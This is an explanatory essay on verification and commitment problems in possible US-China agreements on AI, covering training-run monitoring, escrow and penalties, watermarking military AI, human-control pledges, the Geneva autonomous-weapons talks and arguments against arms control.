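In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Each government chose its number by making a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no scientist had derived either number from an instrument. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

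Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to limit its AI, but each would get warning of what the other was building. Even this modest agreement could start a damaging cycle in which the host, fearing spying, restricts what monitors see. Opponents of the agreement then use the remaining doubts to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying.

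Better analysis can speed up the cycle. A long series of reports containing only "no forbidden run" could still reveal how often a laboratory experiments and how reliable its chips are. The host also has to consider what a future AI system might extract from the monitors' stored data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better tools lower both the minimum access a rival needs and the maximum a host can allow. If the minimum falls from 10 units to 7 while the maximum falls from 12 to 5, a deal is no longer possible.

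Which of the two falls faster is an empirical question, and Daley gives reasons to worry about it but no measurements. The proposed remedy is "filterability", which means the host can check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state. Filterability resembles managed access at chemical plants, except that chemical companies did not have to worry about what later software would find in an old sample.

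Daley also warns that timing matters as much as detection. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the rival learns of it without any advance warning.

### When the prize is too large for ordinary signals

Monitoring shows what a state is doing now, while commitments are meant to affect what it will do later. Patell and Guest model a rival that considers attacking the United States before AI makes the United States too powerful. Sunk costs, one of the standard ways to reassure such a rival, fail completely in their model.

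Suppose, for example, that a war would set the United States back 10 units, and that an aggressive American government would value domination at 100. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 to reassure the rival and avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 110, because it would avoid the war and later dominate. The aggressive government would accept any loss that the restrained one would, so the rival can't tell them apart by the sacrifice. Splitting the sacrifice into instalments fails for the same reason.

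A penalty could instead fall only on a state that abuses its power. If the penalty is above 100, even the aggressive government would do better to hold back. Both kinds of government would accept it, so accepting it still doesn't reveal which kind is in power, but the rival no longer needs to know. In Martin's terms, such a penalty is a commitment and not a signal.

It would also cover a later change in the government's aims, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. The power-shift problem is harder, because a state that becomes strong enough can ignore most penalties. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would still work after the change in power, along with weaker measures that a government could adopt sooner.

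The easiest measure is to add a rule to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave, requiring models to respect other countries' sovereignty. This could begin at once and would reveal almost nothing secret. But it would prove little by itself, since a government could order a version without the rule. Patell and Guest suggest making that harder with a public procedure for changing the specification and strict limits on who can use models that lack the rule.

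Institutional checks could make a surprise attack harder to launch. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could limit the secrecy of programmes that develop weapons with AI. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A law worded that way could miss an AI-enabled strike, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A rival may also read new rules on AI weapons as a hint that the weapons are coming.

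Escrow is more ambitious. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties:

- Timing. If the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date. AI chips might avoid this, because the United States could keep them in another country indefinitely and use them remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them.
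- Size. A sum that is painful today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts, which would not become more abundant.
- Theft. A state with overwhelming power might take its assets back by force, although it would then have to strike the rival and the escrow holder at the same time.

Chips abroad would also be exposed to sabotage by third countries. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller discusses the related idea of leaving American AI facilities open to attack as reassurance. He points out that a state cannot maximise both its protection and its vulnerability.

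Patell and Guest call escrow speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today. They also consider weapons with built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory. A rival would have to verify that nobody could remove the limit and that the United States had no large stock of unrestricted weapons.

Weaker measures could be enough if the rival is already uncertain. In an earlier example, a rival did not attack as long as it saw no more than a 10 percent chance of disaster. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give a state overwhelming power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60 percent chance that it would then abuse its position. The combined risk is 15 percent. Measures that cut the chance of abuse from 60 to 30 percent would lower the combined risk to 7.5 percent. That is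 low enough to prevent an attack, even though the measures would fall far short of proving that the United States would not abuse its power.

### Marking the military systems instead

If nobody can show that a civilian model will stay civilian, armies could make their own AI easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe propose this in *Competition and Collusion*, their chapter in the same volume. Some of the differences they studied earlier came from deliberate choices, such as the Soviet decision to put missiles in silos. The leading states and companies could likewise require military AI systems to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct hardware or separate networks, or explain their decisions in a form that auditors can check.

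Vaynman and Volpe suggest that an "AI cartel" of these states and companies could set the standards, audit military systems and refuse military AI to countries that did not comply. They argue companies would join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported their industry's treaty partly because they could have lost $600 million a year by staying outside it. Governments are also large customers for AI and could buy only from members.

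The watermark would identify only systems whose owners chose to mark them, so an unmarked model could still end up in a military headquarters. The rule would still make hidden military use easier to condemn, because an army could no longer say that it had only bought an ordinary commercial product. Marking systems would also show an enemy which ones to attack. Vaynman and Volpe describe the markers as preliminary examples, and nobody has shown that a watermark would survive an owner's attempt to remove it.

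Vaynman and Volpe say that a cartel would also need any secret lead from cheating to be short and small, and that being first to a major breakthrough must not let one state overpower the rest. These conditions fail in Patell and Guest's hardest case.

### Human control and the Geneva talks

Governments have so far preferred broader statements about conduct. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that the US treasury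 secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Such a promise reveals no secrets and takes effect at once, but outsiders can hardly check it. A drone that a person has authorised to fire looks the same from the ground as one that chose its own target. The word "involved" is also vague. If one team had approved the 1,000 strikes that Maven supported in 24 hours of the war with Iran one by one, it would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Signed records of who approved what, and when, would be better evidence but would expose how an army chooses its targets.

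Talks on autonomous weapons may produce more precise rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

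Armies are moving ahead before the text is finished. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that, under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims to have the new command start operating by October 2027. That is about a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish.

### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat. They expect US courts to make American companies comply, and the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They also argue that a rule that slowed everyone would help China catch up, since it is behind in leading models and chips. They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a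 fraudulent email without any visible change for an inspector to find. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and expertise, and to move as fast as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about models is largely right, but it applies less well to chips, which inspectors can count and whose production a few companies control. Their own policy also depends on that concentration, and their examples show how easily buyers can get around export controls. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chips that evade export controls would also be missing from any register, so both policies need better tracking.

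The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems is a serious problem. A secret project in the United States would have to survive journalists, lawsuits and employees who can speak fairly freely, while one in China would not face the same scrutiny. This is a reason to demand verification instead of trusting signatures, but for the same reason verification would probably work better on the American side. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, replies to sceptics that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Much of that reply depends on equipment that nobody has yet tested against a determined state.

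Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. They say other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. The case therefore illustrates the danger of weak penalties more than that of weak detection.

Dodge and Hochberg disagree with Patell and Guest most about how dangerous American success would be. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep its technological superiority for as long as possible, and think export controls could preserve it for up to ten years. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that expects to fall permanently behind may attack first. If the risk of such an attack is small, reassuring China has little value to the United States, but if it is large, denying China chips could increase it.

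### Testing the methods together

Joint experiments could settle part of this dispute before anyone signs a treaty. Brundage bases this idea on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to find out how well their methods worked. He suggests that rival militaries might eventually test each other's AI systems in a similar way, but that the first pilots should involve commercial systems. The two sides could share information in small steps, each waiting for the other to respond. Daley cites another precedent, in which an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and warns that there will be less time to do this for AI.

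Some technical trials have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that supplies measuring equipment for this research, describes pilots that include recomputing declared work on a rack of H200 chips. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a data centre that outsiders could verify completely.

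These trials could show how well a method catches cheating and how much information it leaks, but an American trial will not persuade China if Chinese scientists had no part in it. One possible forum for working together is the intergovernmental dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to open in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* says that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The United States announced a dialogue in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid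 AI tensions* (September 2026). IFP wants the United States to use these talks to prepare verification measures with China.
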